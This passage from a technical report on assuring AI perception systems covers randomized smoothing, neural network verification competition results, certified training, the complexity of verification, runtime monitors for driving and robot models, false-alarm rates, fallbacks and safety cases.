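Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, not its internal structure, so it can work on much larger models. It builds a smoothed model from the original one. The smoothed model makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on every noisy copy, and outputs the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

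Let p_A be the probability that the original model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. The smoothed model's answer then cannot change for any input closer than:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two points are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. The formula works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the runner-up cannot become the most common output.

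This radius measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by up to 0.64. But if the change is spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values, a common size for classifiers, each value can change by only 0.0017, less than half of one step on a 0-to-255 scale.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. The original can still change its answer within the radius, so a developer has to deploy the smoothed version, with all the extra runs it requires. The guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence, because the developer can only estimate p_A. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, a developer who wants 99.9% confidence can assume only that p_A is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56. More noise can increase the radius, but it also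 makes the images harder to classify.

### What verification tools can prove

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs rival tools on the same problems every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports that the latest edition compared 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

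The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on a selection of tasks. The cruise-control problems belonged to a separate track, so the total excludes them.

| Task | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising German traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Detecting objects with a small YOLO network | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
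| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Filtering messages to chatbots, including medical ones | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying images with small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying images with networks trained for robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Whole main track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

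Over a third of the settled problems ended in a counterexample, so a settled problem is not always a proof that outputs are stable. The percentages are also a poor guide to how robust neural networks are in general, because for some tasks the organisers of the problem set removed cases that were too easy to prove or had obvious counterexamples.

The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for driving. The networks classified German signs with 96% and 95% accuracy at the two larger image sizes, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 problems, and no tool proved any of the outputs stable. The problems allowed each pixel value to change by 1 to 15, presumably out of 255. The networks were unusual because they restrict most of their internal numbers to +1 or −1 to save energy. The tools may handle such networks badly, so some outputs in the nine unsettled problems could be stable.

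The YOLO result looks much better, but the network was a cut-down version that took images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property was also fairly weak. It required at least one box to keep identifying the right object but allowed extra boxes with wrong labels, so a network that detected a real pedestrian and a nonexistent lorry would pass.

The medical case comes from a benchmark called safeNLP. Its small filters screen messages before they reach a larger chatbot, one for medical queries and another for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The benchmark converts many rewordings of each message into lists of 30 numbers and uses the smallest box that contains them all. The filter must give every point in that box the same class.

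This is closer to the rewording problem in triage than pixel changes are, but the match is loose. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 counterexamples cannot be counted as 662 messages that would fool the filter. A patient's wording might also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The published totals combine the two filters, so the medical filter's share is unclear.

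Networks in the competition had between a few hundred parameters (adjustable numbers) and 138 million. The largest was an image classifier called VGG-16, for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, although some allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers use the same basic design as large language models, but they had fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Even so, the winner failed to solve 77 of the 200 vision transformer problems. The tools have improved, however. Some of the aircraft problems originally took days or never finished, and in 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

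### The cost in accuracy

Developers can make proofs easier through certified training, in which they calculate bounds on a network's outputs during training and penalise the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove local robustness.

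| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tool ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary classifiers get well over 95% of these photographs right. Even the weaker guarantee therefore comes with a large loss of accuracy, and a network with the stronger one is wrong more than 40% of the time. A hospital would have little reason to choose a more stable model if it missed more cancers.

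Some of the certified accuracy is missing because the tool ran out of time. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified score than the standard one, but the tool also reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on more of the wide network's images. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, so these figures don't show which network is more stable.

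### Errors in the proofs themselves

Verification tools have bugs, like other programs. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, had none and finished second, settling 3,108 problems.

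A wrong proof can be hard to catch. A tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 vision-transformer properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. That problem set excluded most of the cases with known counterexamples, so it was a weak test for false proofs. On another task, only eight of the 72 problems had counterexamples, and ACT gave a wrong or invalid answer on seven of those eight. It seems best not to rely on its 200 proofs until another tool confirms them. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

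Rounding causes a subtler problem. On the 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. Those add up to 51, so the tools must have contradicted each other on at least one problem, yet neither lost points. The likely reason is a scoring rule. A counterexample that violates the property only when the organisers allow an output error of 0.0001 earns full points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

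Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results. This rounding, which can also change a language model's next word, could push a proven output across its threshold if the proof left almost no margin. Requiring y to be above 0.001 instead of 0, for example, would prevent many of these cases.

### How hard exact proofs are

Large networks are hard to verify partly because the problem itself is hard, not only because the software is slow. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given region is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but a method that could always quickly find one, or show that none existed, would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that seem hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification remains hard in this sense (coNP-hard) even for a network with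 one hidden layer and one output.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and real networks might be easier to verify. For some problems, adding a little random noise to the numbers makes even the hard cases easy, because those cases are so contrived. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that this is not true of exact verification. The competition results still show that tools can settle many practical problems.

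NP-completeness does not establish how slow the best possible method must be. To get more specific limits, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n yes/no variables, must grow exponentially with n. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used this assumption to derive a limit for deciding whether a ReLU network can give a positive output. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and a description of length N, the time would have to be roughly N raised to a power that grows with (ℓ + d)². Known methods already come close to this limit, so there seems to be little room for improvement.

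In October 2026 that assumption turned out to be false. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered OpenAI's proof in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on their theoretical computer science blog, *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in n. The limit on ReLU networks has therefore lost its support, although it could still be true. The NP-completeness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis.

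The refutation does not make verification faster for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A practical improvement would need a different algorithm, and there is now less reason to think one is impossible.

### Fog, scanners and pixel distances

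Critics of local robustness object that small pixel changes have little to do with the changes that cause trouble in practice. Fog can alter most of an image by far more than 8/255. An ε large enough to include fog would also include images in which the pedestrian has disappeared, and a model should not give all of these images the same output. Similarly, a proof about small changes to the old mammograms would have given no warning of the jump in recalls that De Vries and colleagues found after a software upgrade, unless the new images lay within ε of the old ones.

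One reply is to prove stability over the realistic change itself. A change in brightness, for example, moves every pixel by the same amount b, so the proof has only one unknown. In the network from the first worked example, the inputs become 1.0 + b and 0.5 + b. Their difference is always 0.5, so h₁ = 0.5, and h₂ = ReLU(0.5 + 2b). If b can be anything from −0.5 to 0.1, y stays between 0.1 and 0.8, and the car always brakes. A pixel-distance proof could not cover that much darkening, because it lets the inputs vary independently, and y can then fall to zero when each moves by 0.15.

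Rotation works similarly, with the angle as the unknown, though the calculation is messier because each new pixel blends several old ones. The competition includes two tasks of this general kind. In one, MetaRoom, the camera moves or turns slightly in an indoor scene, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and found counterexamples for six. The movements were extremely small, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. The benchmark also converts each movement into a separate range for every pixel, which again includes many images that no camera movement could produce. These conditions are very different from a dirty lens or a camera that has slipped in its mount.

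The other task involves slanted handwritten digits. A generative model (one that produces images) takes a digit and a few numbers describing the slant, and the proof covers every image it can produce from a range of those numbers. Several tools settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. In principle, a developer could do the same with a model that generates images of fog. The proof would cover only the fog this model can generate, so someone would still have to test whether real fog looks like that.

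So the reply is convincing for changes with a simple formula, such as brightness, and much weaker for weather. It seems weakest for a new scanner, which can change many things about an image at once. A hospital would probably learn more from repeat images taken on the new scanner than from a proof based on a guess about how the two scanners differ.

### Guarantees for the whole control loop

Another reply is to prove that the whole system stays safe instead of requiring stable outputs. For a car, the proof would cover the control loop, which is the repeated cycle in which the car senses its surroundings, chooses an action and moves. If the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance, some variation in the detector's outputs may not matter.

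Such proofs already exist for simple systems. The competition's cersyve task combines a controller, a model of how the system moves and a safety condition into a single network. Verifiers then try to prove or refute that the condition holds across the entire range of states. α,β-CROWN proved it for six of the 12 problems and refuted it for the other six. These systems have only two to six variables, such as position and speed, and no camera. A proof for a system with a camera also requires someone to specify how large the perception software's errors can be.

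Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, attempt this for a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. One neural network detects the vehicle ahead and another detects the lane. The researchers' method has three steps:

1. Take the distance, lane position and angle that the perception software reports, and estimate the set of true situations that could have produced that report.
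2. Choose the riskiest situation in the set, ignoring any from which the car could no longer be kept safe.
3. Control the car as if that situation were the true one.

For instance, if the software reports a vehicle 30 m ahead but the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 33 m, the car acts as if it were 22 m. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under certain assumptions. The car acts on the riskiest situation in the set of possible ones, and the true situation is in that set, so it can't be riskier than the one the car assumes. They define risk so that any action that is safe in a riskier situation is also safe in a less risky one, which means the car's action is safe in the true situation too.

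They tested the method in 54 simulated scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect information, the car was safe in all 54. With the real perception software, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%). In the scenarios the car completed safely, it took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect information, so the method did not succeed merely by making the car drive very slowly.

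The other 12 scenarios do not contradict the proof, which guarantees safety only if the estimated set always contains the true situation. The researchers found from their records that this condition had failed in all 12. They had trained another neural network to estimate the set, using about 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving, and on new data the set contained the true situation only 91.2% of the time.

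This is still an improvement on pixel distances, because the assumption concerns errors that matter for driving, such as misjudging a gap in fog. Testers can measure how often the assumption fails, but only where they know the true situation, as in a simulator. A car on the road doesn't have that information, so it cannot directly check whether the guarantee still applies.

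## The case for monitoring outputs while the system runs

On a real road, no simulator supplies the true situation, and neither a finite set of tests nor a proof about particular inputs can cover everything a car will encounter. Supporters of runtime monitoring conclude that checking must continue after release. A runtime monitor is a separate check on a model in operation. It raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, which is a safer action such as slowing down or asking a person to decide.

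A monitor for ordinary software can often check directly whether the program's state breaks a rule. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that a monitor for perception doesn't have the true answer while the system runs, so it needs indirect evidence, such as predictions that are inconsistent over time.

### Running monitors before release

Developers can run the same monitors before deployment, most cheaply by replaying recorded drives. This can also expose mistakes in the data. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), a monitoring tool found three frames in which the dataset's labels were inconsistent.

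A simulator also supplies the true situation, so developers can look for cases where the monitor fails. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) did this with a monitor that predicts collisions. They searched for simulated scenes in which its predictions were badly wrong, retrained it with those scenes, and repeated the process for five rounds. On a set of highway collisions that the original monitor had predicted poorly, the share of dangerous frames flagged rose from 25.3% to 39.8%. Retraining with randomly chosen scenes raised it only to 28.5%.

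Hospitals can run a model silently alongside clinicians. A silent run in the London breast-screening study revealed that the threshold was badly set. But a silent run can't show how clinicians would respond to alarms, because the clinicians don't see any.

### Persistence of labels and paths

The simplest monitors check that an object does not vanish, jump or change its label between frames. Engineers often write these checks in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time that includes terms such as "always", "previously" and "until". Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, give two examples:

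- If the detector is more than 80% confident in an object that is away from the edges of the image, the same object must appear in the previous frame with more than 70% confidence.
- At least 30% of an object's box must overlap with its box in the previous frame.

Suppose a pedestrian's box is 100 pixels wide and moves 40 pixels sideways between frames. The overlap is 60%, so the pedestrian satisfies the second rule. At half the frame rate, the box moves 80 pixels between frames and the overlap falls to 20%, which breaks the rule even though the pedestrian's speed hasn't changed. The limits therefore have to be set for the camera's frame rate.

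These checks are fast. In simulations, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that checking each rule took less than a millisecond per frame with ten objects in view. They did not report how often the alarms were correct.

A persistence check needs at least two frames, but it would still have raised an alarm early enough in Tempe. The pedestrian's label had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, and by the rough estimate given earlier, the car could still have stopped if it had started responding by about 3.3 seconds before impact. How useful the alarm would have been is unclear, because nobody has published how often labels changed harmlessly on Uber's other drives.

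Persistence checks miss any error that stays the same from frame to frame, including an object that the detector never reports. They can also raise false alarms. A child who steps out from behind a parked van may appear suddenly in the middle of the image, which breaks a rule against sudden appearances even though the detector is working correctly.

Another weakness is that the rules rely on the outputs they are supposed to check. Under one rule in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, an object that leaves the right side of the image may reappear within the next second only from the right. The monitor can apply this rule only if the tracker gives the object the same identity in both sightings. When the tracker's identities were inconsistent, the rule failed to apply to cases it should have covered.

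More abstract rules, such as "keep clear of pedestrians until they have crossed", need another learned model to turn images into facts. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticise these models as often expensive, brittle and a poor match for what the rule means, and instead write their rules directly about a network's numerical representation of the scene. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) keeps the extra model but measures its errors on examples with known answers, then adds a safety margin that should be large enough for a chosen share of new cases. On recorded Waymo drives, the margin was large enough for the chosen share of cases, but it can fail if new cases differ from the examples.

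### Disagreement between sensors, models and altered images

A monitor can also compare two outputs from the same moment, so it does not need to wait for a second frame. If the camera detects a cyclist and the lidar detects nothing, at least one of them is wrong. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) points out that adding sensors only for monitoring may cost too much in production cars. Comparing sensors also cannot reveal an object that every sensor misses. Similarly, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that a monitor that compares a driving model's written reasoning with its path cannot detect an unsafe plan that matches the reasoning.

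Metamorphic relations can work as live checks too. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, tested this on a small rover that follows a taped track. Their most successful check on the rover makes a mirror image of each camera frame, runs the steering model on both versions, and calculates:

u = |−s − s′|

Here s is the steering angle for the original image and s′ the angle for its mirror image. A model that steers 10° right for the original should steer 10° left for the mirror image. If it steers only 4° left, u is 6°. The monitor combines the scores of ten frames so that a single odd frame does not trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm when the combined score is more than 10% above the highest score from seven normal laps.

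Ayerdi and colleagues compared this with disagreement among ten separately trained steering models, Monte Carlo dropout, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its training images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly. For two tracks, the table gives the share of recordings in which each monitor raised an alarm. The rover left the track in every recording in the last three columns, so higher values are better there.

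| Monitor | Normal laps | Camera images altered | Surroundings altered | Faulty steering model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 0% / 10% | 35% / 65% | 44% / 56% | 100% / 100% |
| Ten models | 7% / 3% | 31% / 37% | 11% / 11% | 53% / 33% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 33% |
| Best autoencoder | 0% / 0% | 17% / 27% | 18% / 11% | 12% / 9% |

The mirror check did best throughout, but the results for altered surroundings come from only nine recordings per track. The check also raised an alarm in 53% and 23% of the laps in which a faulty model stayed on the track. Those alarms may not count as false, since the model was faulty.

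How early the alarm must come also matters. When something had changed the camera images, the rover left the track after about five to seven seconds on average, and every monitor did much worse if its alarm had to come one or two seconds earlier. Faulty models took 20 to 40 seconds to fail, and requiring the mirror check to raise its alarm four seconds earlier made almost no difference.

The monitors ranked differently on a second system, a simulated car in rain, fog and snow. A type of autoencoder that had detected at most 10% of failures on the rover detected every failure on the car, with a 17% false alarm rate. The mirror check detected 54%. So a developer probably can't choose a monitor from published results on a different vehicle.

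The mirror check also has limitations. A model that drives straight at an obstacle in both the original and mirrored versions scores zero, meaning the check finds no inconsistency. The mirror relation also doesn't hold for manoeuvres such as overtaking, which drivers can usually do on only one side.

### Confidence and abstention

A monitor can use the model's own confidence instead of comparing outputs, since the confidence is available as soon as the output is. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) is about selective prediction, in which a model abstains when its confidence is low. A higher confidence threshold should make the remaining answers more accurate, but it leaves more cases for someone else to decide.

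This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which calibration does not guarantee. In a calibrated model, answers given with, say, 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose a model is 90% confident about every one of 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it is as confident in its 100 wrong answers as in its right ones. Rabanser shows that calibration alone cannot fix such failures to rank right answers above wrong ones. One alternative in the thesis is to compare predictions from versions of the model saved at different points in training, and abstain when they disagree.

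Confidence scores are a particularly poor guide to missed objects, because the detector may have produced no output to score. Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether a lidar detector's highest confidence score could reveal frames in which it had missed a road user. The AUC was 0.436, where 0.5 is chance. They think this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that the detector gives a high score.

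### Monitors that learn to predict failure

A monitor can use past failures to learn which signals tend to precede them. Yatbaz and colleagues recorded the internal activity of their lidar detector and summarised each channel with five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. They trained a small network on these statistics to predict whether the detector had missed a road user in a corridor up to 50 m ahead. The detector made such a miss in 15.25% of the 6,019 test frames.

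The monitor's AUC was 0.686 with one frame at a time and 0.704 with four frames covering 1.5 seconds. To catch 95% of the misses, the four-frame monitor had to raise an alarm on 75.9% of the good frames, down from 81.8% with one frame. By those figures, about 18% of its alarms would be right, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm on every frame. The paper presents the monitor as a supporting signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism in its own right, which seems fair.

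*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor designed to be readable by people. It learned ten "fuzzy" rules linking conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to a camera detector's mistakes. Two of the rules identified unreliable conditions, one of which was a dark, low-contrast city street at night. A developer could use such a rule before release to restrict where the car may drive.

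The fuzzy monitor did badly as a live monitor. Salvi and colleagues' results don't support their claim that it improved safety more than rival monitors did. The detector missed an object in roughly 40% of the test images. Judging by the published scores, the fuzzy monitor flagged about 4% of those images, while a monitor that answered at random flagged about half. The fuzzy monitor flagged none of the misses that could have led to hitting a stopped car ahead, although there were only around ten of these.

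Its strength was that it needlessly flagged only 1.4% of the images, compared with 23.6% for the random monitor. But a monitor that never raised an alarm would needlessly flag none. Salvi and colleagues argue that the monitor had little to catch because they tested it only in conditions where the detector was already reliable. That could explain the result for hazardous misses, but a 40% rate of missed objects is hard to reconcile with a reliable detector.

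Cheng and colleagues' monitor predicts further ahead. It combines the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands over ten time steps to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. They tested it in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The table shows the results before the extra retraining, with a threshold intended to flag 5% of safe frames.

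| | Highway, with cars cutting in | Junction without traffic signals for turning cars |
|---|---|---|
| Frames within 3 seconds of a collision | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| Share of those frames flagged | 47.0% | 76.3% |
| Share of flagged frames that were right | 20.4% | 56.3% |

In the simulated highway scenarios, a simple rule based on the time until two vehicles would collide flagged only 23.1% of the dangerous frames. The learned monitor was clearly better, but four in five of its highway alarms were false. That share would be much higher on real roads, because a quarter of the simulated highway scenarios ended in a collision and real collisions are much rarer.

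When the monitor detected a coming highway collision, it gave 2.3 seconds of warning on average. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car covers about 69 m in that time, but it would need about 85 m to stop under the braking limits assumed for the Tempe estimate. The warning could still help, because a car often doesn't need to stop fully when another cuts in, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that three seconds may not be enough time to intervene.

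### Early warnings from reworded instructions

In robots that follow written instructions, a monitor can reword the instruction and compare the resulting actions. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested this on a simulated robot arm, with a mug added as a distraction. The robot acted only on the original instruction, while the monitor measured how far its planned movements would have differed under three paraphrases. The robot failed in 51 of 500 attempts.

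Disagreement between paraphrases gave some warning from the first planning step, with an AUC of about 0.60. Three other signals were no better than chance until around the eighth step. By about the twelfth, two of them had higher AUCs than paraphrase disagreement, at 0.70 to 0.79. One was how much the plan changed from one step to the next, and the other was how much it changed when the researchers added noise inside the network.

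An early warning leaves more time to intervene, but this one was weak. To catch 80% of the failures within the first five steps, the monitor also had to raise false alarms in 67.5% of the successful attempts. That would mean about 41 correct alarms and 303 false ones, so 12% of the alarms would be correct, compared with a failure rate of 10% across all attempts. Checking four wordings also took about three times as long as checking one.

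The study also found a measurement bias that could affect other research on monitors. Successful attempts ended early while failed ones ran to the time limit, so a signal's highest value over a whole attempt tended to be larger in failures because they lasted longer. The signal based on changes of plan had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the standard tasks when measured this way, but it was statistically indistinguishable from chance when measured over only the first five steps.

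Alarm thresholds did not transfer well either. Li and colleagues set one so that 10% of planning steps would exceed it, but on a different set of tasks 39% did. The fallback that an alarm triggers can also change how often the alarm goes off. Even on similar tasks, the share of steps above the threshold rose to 33% when the robot responded to disagreement by planning more often, because more of its planning steps then came at difficult moments.

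### Why most alarms are false

Faults are rare in a system good enough to release, and this makes even an accurate monitor wrong most of the time. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of faults, raises a false alarm on 5% of good frames, and faults occur in 1 frame in 1,000. Out of a million frames:

- 1,000 have a fault, and the monitor catches 900 of them.
- 999,000 are good, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 49,950.
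- The share of alarms that are right is 900 / (900 + 49,950) ≈ 1.8%.

At ten frames per second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. If faults occurred in 1 frame in 10, 67% of its alarms would be correct. A test set with many faults can therefore make a monitor look far more useful than it would be on the road.

The usual remedy is to require alarms in several frames in a row. This works if a fault lasts long enough and the monitor's errors in each frame are independent, since three consecutive false alarms then have a probability of only 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But errors are rarely independent. A reflection that causes an error in one frame will probably still be there in the next. The right half of the table uses invented figures to illustrate this. After an alarm, the monitor raises another in the next frame 95% of the time during a fault and 80% of the time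 otherwise.

| Alarms required in a row | Independent errors: faults caught | Independent errors: alarms that are right | Correlated errors: faults caught | Correlated errors: alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.8% | 90% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 81% | 24% | 86% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 73% | 85% | 81% | 2.5% |

Yatbaz and colleagues got a small gain from combining four frames, which looks much more like the right half of the table than the left. Waiting for repeated alarms also reduces detections. In Cheng and colleagues' highway test, the monitor detected 81.3% of the collisions when one alarm was enough, but 34.7% when it needed ten in a row.

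One advantage of correlation is that false alarms come in bursts. In one minute, a 5% false alarm rate could mean 30 separate alarms or a single three-second burst, which a driver would find much easier to tolerate.

Combining several models or wordings runs into the same limit. Li and colleagues split the error of an average of K actions into two parts:

average squared error = (average bias)² + (average variance) / K

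The variance is random scatter that shrinks as K grows. The bias is the error that remains after the scatter averages out, and if all the members share it, adding more of them does not reduce it. An older robot model, OpenVLA, succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with the exact instruction from its training and in 47.6% with a paraphrase. Choosing the most central action raised success to 53.2% when the actions came from three paraphrases, and to 58.0% when they were four random samples from one paraphrase. Both methods recovered only a small part of the loss because the paraphrases mostly caused similar errors. Members that share a bias may also agree with each other, in which case a monitor based on disagreement raises no alarm.

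### Fallbacks and their risks

An alarm prevents harm only if it leads to a safer action. Most of these studies only compared alarms with later failures, so there is little evidence on this step. Li and colleagues did act on the alarm, making the robot plan more often when the paraphrases disagreed. Its success rate did not measurably change, but it was already succeeding in about 97% of attempts at those tasks, which left little room for improvement.

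Slowing down seems the most sensible response to a weak alarm. With braking at 7 m/s², dropping from 20 to 15 m/s shortens the braking distance from about 29 m to 16 m, and a false alarm delays the car by only a few seconds. But repeated slowing for no visible reason could confuse the drivers behind. Slowing may also not be enough, as with the Waymo car that slowed for floodwater and then drove into it.

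Stopping immediately protects better against a hazard ahead, but a stationary car on a fast road can be hit from behind and may block an ambulance. Pulling over first is safer, but the car has to find a clear space using the same perception system that triggered the alarm. False alarms are also more dangerous when the response is abrupt, which is why Uber suppressed emergency braking for one second.

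Handing control to a person works only if the person is ready. Salvi and colleagues warn that a monitor with many false alarms would cause frequent takeover requests. A driver who gets several needless requests a day may start to respond more slowly, and two or three seconds is not long to look up, understand the scene and act. A remote assistant may be ready but still make a mistake, as in the Austin school-bus incident.

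In medicine, the usual fallback is to refer the case to a clinician. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, and a monitor has the same 90% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate as before. It would refer 585 scans, of which 90 would be real mistakes. That is a much better ratio than on the road, and a doctor has minutes instead of seconds to respond. But the extra reading could delay urgent cases, and the monitor would miss the other ten mistakes, which doctors might trust more than they would without a monitor. For a triage chatbot, abstaining usually means telling the patient to see someone in person. This is safer than wrongly advising them to stay at home, if they can get an appointment in time.

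## The case for judging the whole system by outcomes

Many safety engineers prefer to judge the whole system by its outcomes because one part often relies on another to prevent harm. A triage chatbot that refers a patient to a clinic relies on the clinic, and a monitor in a car relies on the brakes. People are harmed when a car hits them, or when a screening service misses a woman's cancer or calls back a healthy patient. If an object's label flickers in the car's software but the car still keeps its distance, the flicker harms nobody.

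On this view, a developer should start with the ways the system could injure someone, then examine how it behaves around each of these hazards and how often people get hurt. This helps to separate serious inconsistencies from trivial ones. Switching between "car" and "lorry" rarely matters, because a driver should avoid hitting either, but switching between "vehicle" and "other" mattered in Tempe because it changed the path the system predicted.

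### How a safety case is built

A safety case makes a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets", and presents evidence with an argument for why it supports the claim. The claim covers a particular use in a specified environment, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains, so a case for driving in Phoenix would not cover driving in snow.

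Developers usually break a large claim into smaller ones that they can check. Koopman's example, reported by UL Standards & Engagement, splits the claim that a car avoids pedestrians into two. The car steers around pedestrians it detects, and it stops if it can't steer around them. Writing this down shows that both actions depend on detecting the pedestrian, so the developer also needs a claim about detection.

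Suppose a developer claims that label changes do not cause collisions on city streets at up to 45 mph. The table shows one way the developer could support this claim, using each kind of evidence discussed so far.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A label change never erases an object's tracking history | Proof or code review, since this part of the software follows written rules | The tracker may treat one person as two objects |
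| A label change barely alters the gap the car leaves | Metamorphic tests that swap labels in simulated drives | Some scenes remain untried |
| The car brakes in time if errors in position stay within a stated range | Proof about the control loop | Errors may fall outside the range |
| Repeated label changes make the car slow down within half a second | Monitor results from recorded drives, including false alarms | The monitor may fail in the same scenes as the detector |

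Uber's 2018 software would have failed on the first row. A proof alone would not be enough for the third row, because the estimated range in Miao and colleagues' simulations sometimes did not include the true situation.

Combining the rows also takes care, because the failures may not be independent. Suppose a dangerous label change happens once every 10,000 miles, the car handles 99.9% of them safely, and the monitor catches 90% of the rest. Multiplying these rates gives one collision per 100 million miles. But if the monitor always fails in the scenes where the car does, the rate is one per 10 million miles.

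A reviewer should also ask how else a label change could cause a collision. If the system briefly labels a signpost as a pedestrian, the car may brake hard and another driver may hit it from behind. Nothing in the table rules this out, so the developer would have to add a claim about needless braking. The method depends heavily on people identifying the relevant hazards.

### What the standards ask for

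Three documents guide this work for road vehicles. They differ from ISO 26262, the car industry's older functional safety standard, which covers hardware and software failures. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO 26262 was not designed for the performance limitations of AI. For example, a camera and its software can mistake a cyclist for a signpost even when both work as built.

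ISO 21448 (2022) deals with this kind of shortcoming. It applies where safety depends on a system's awareness of its surroundings through sensors and algorithms. It covers systems ranging from emergency braking to fully driverless cars.

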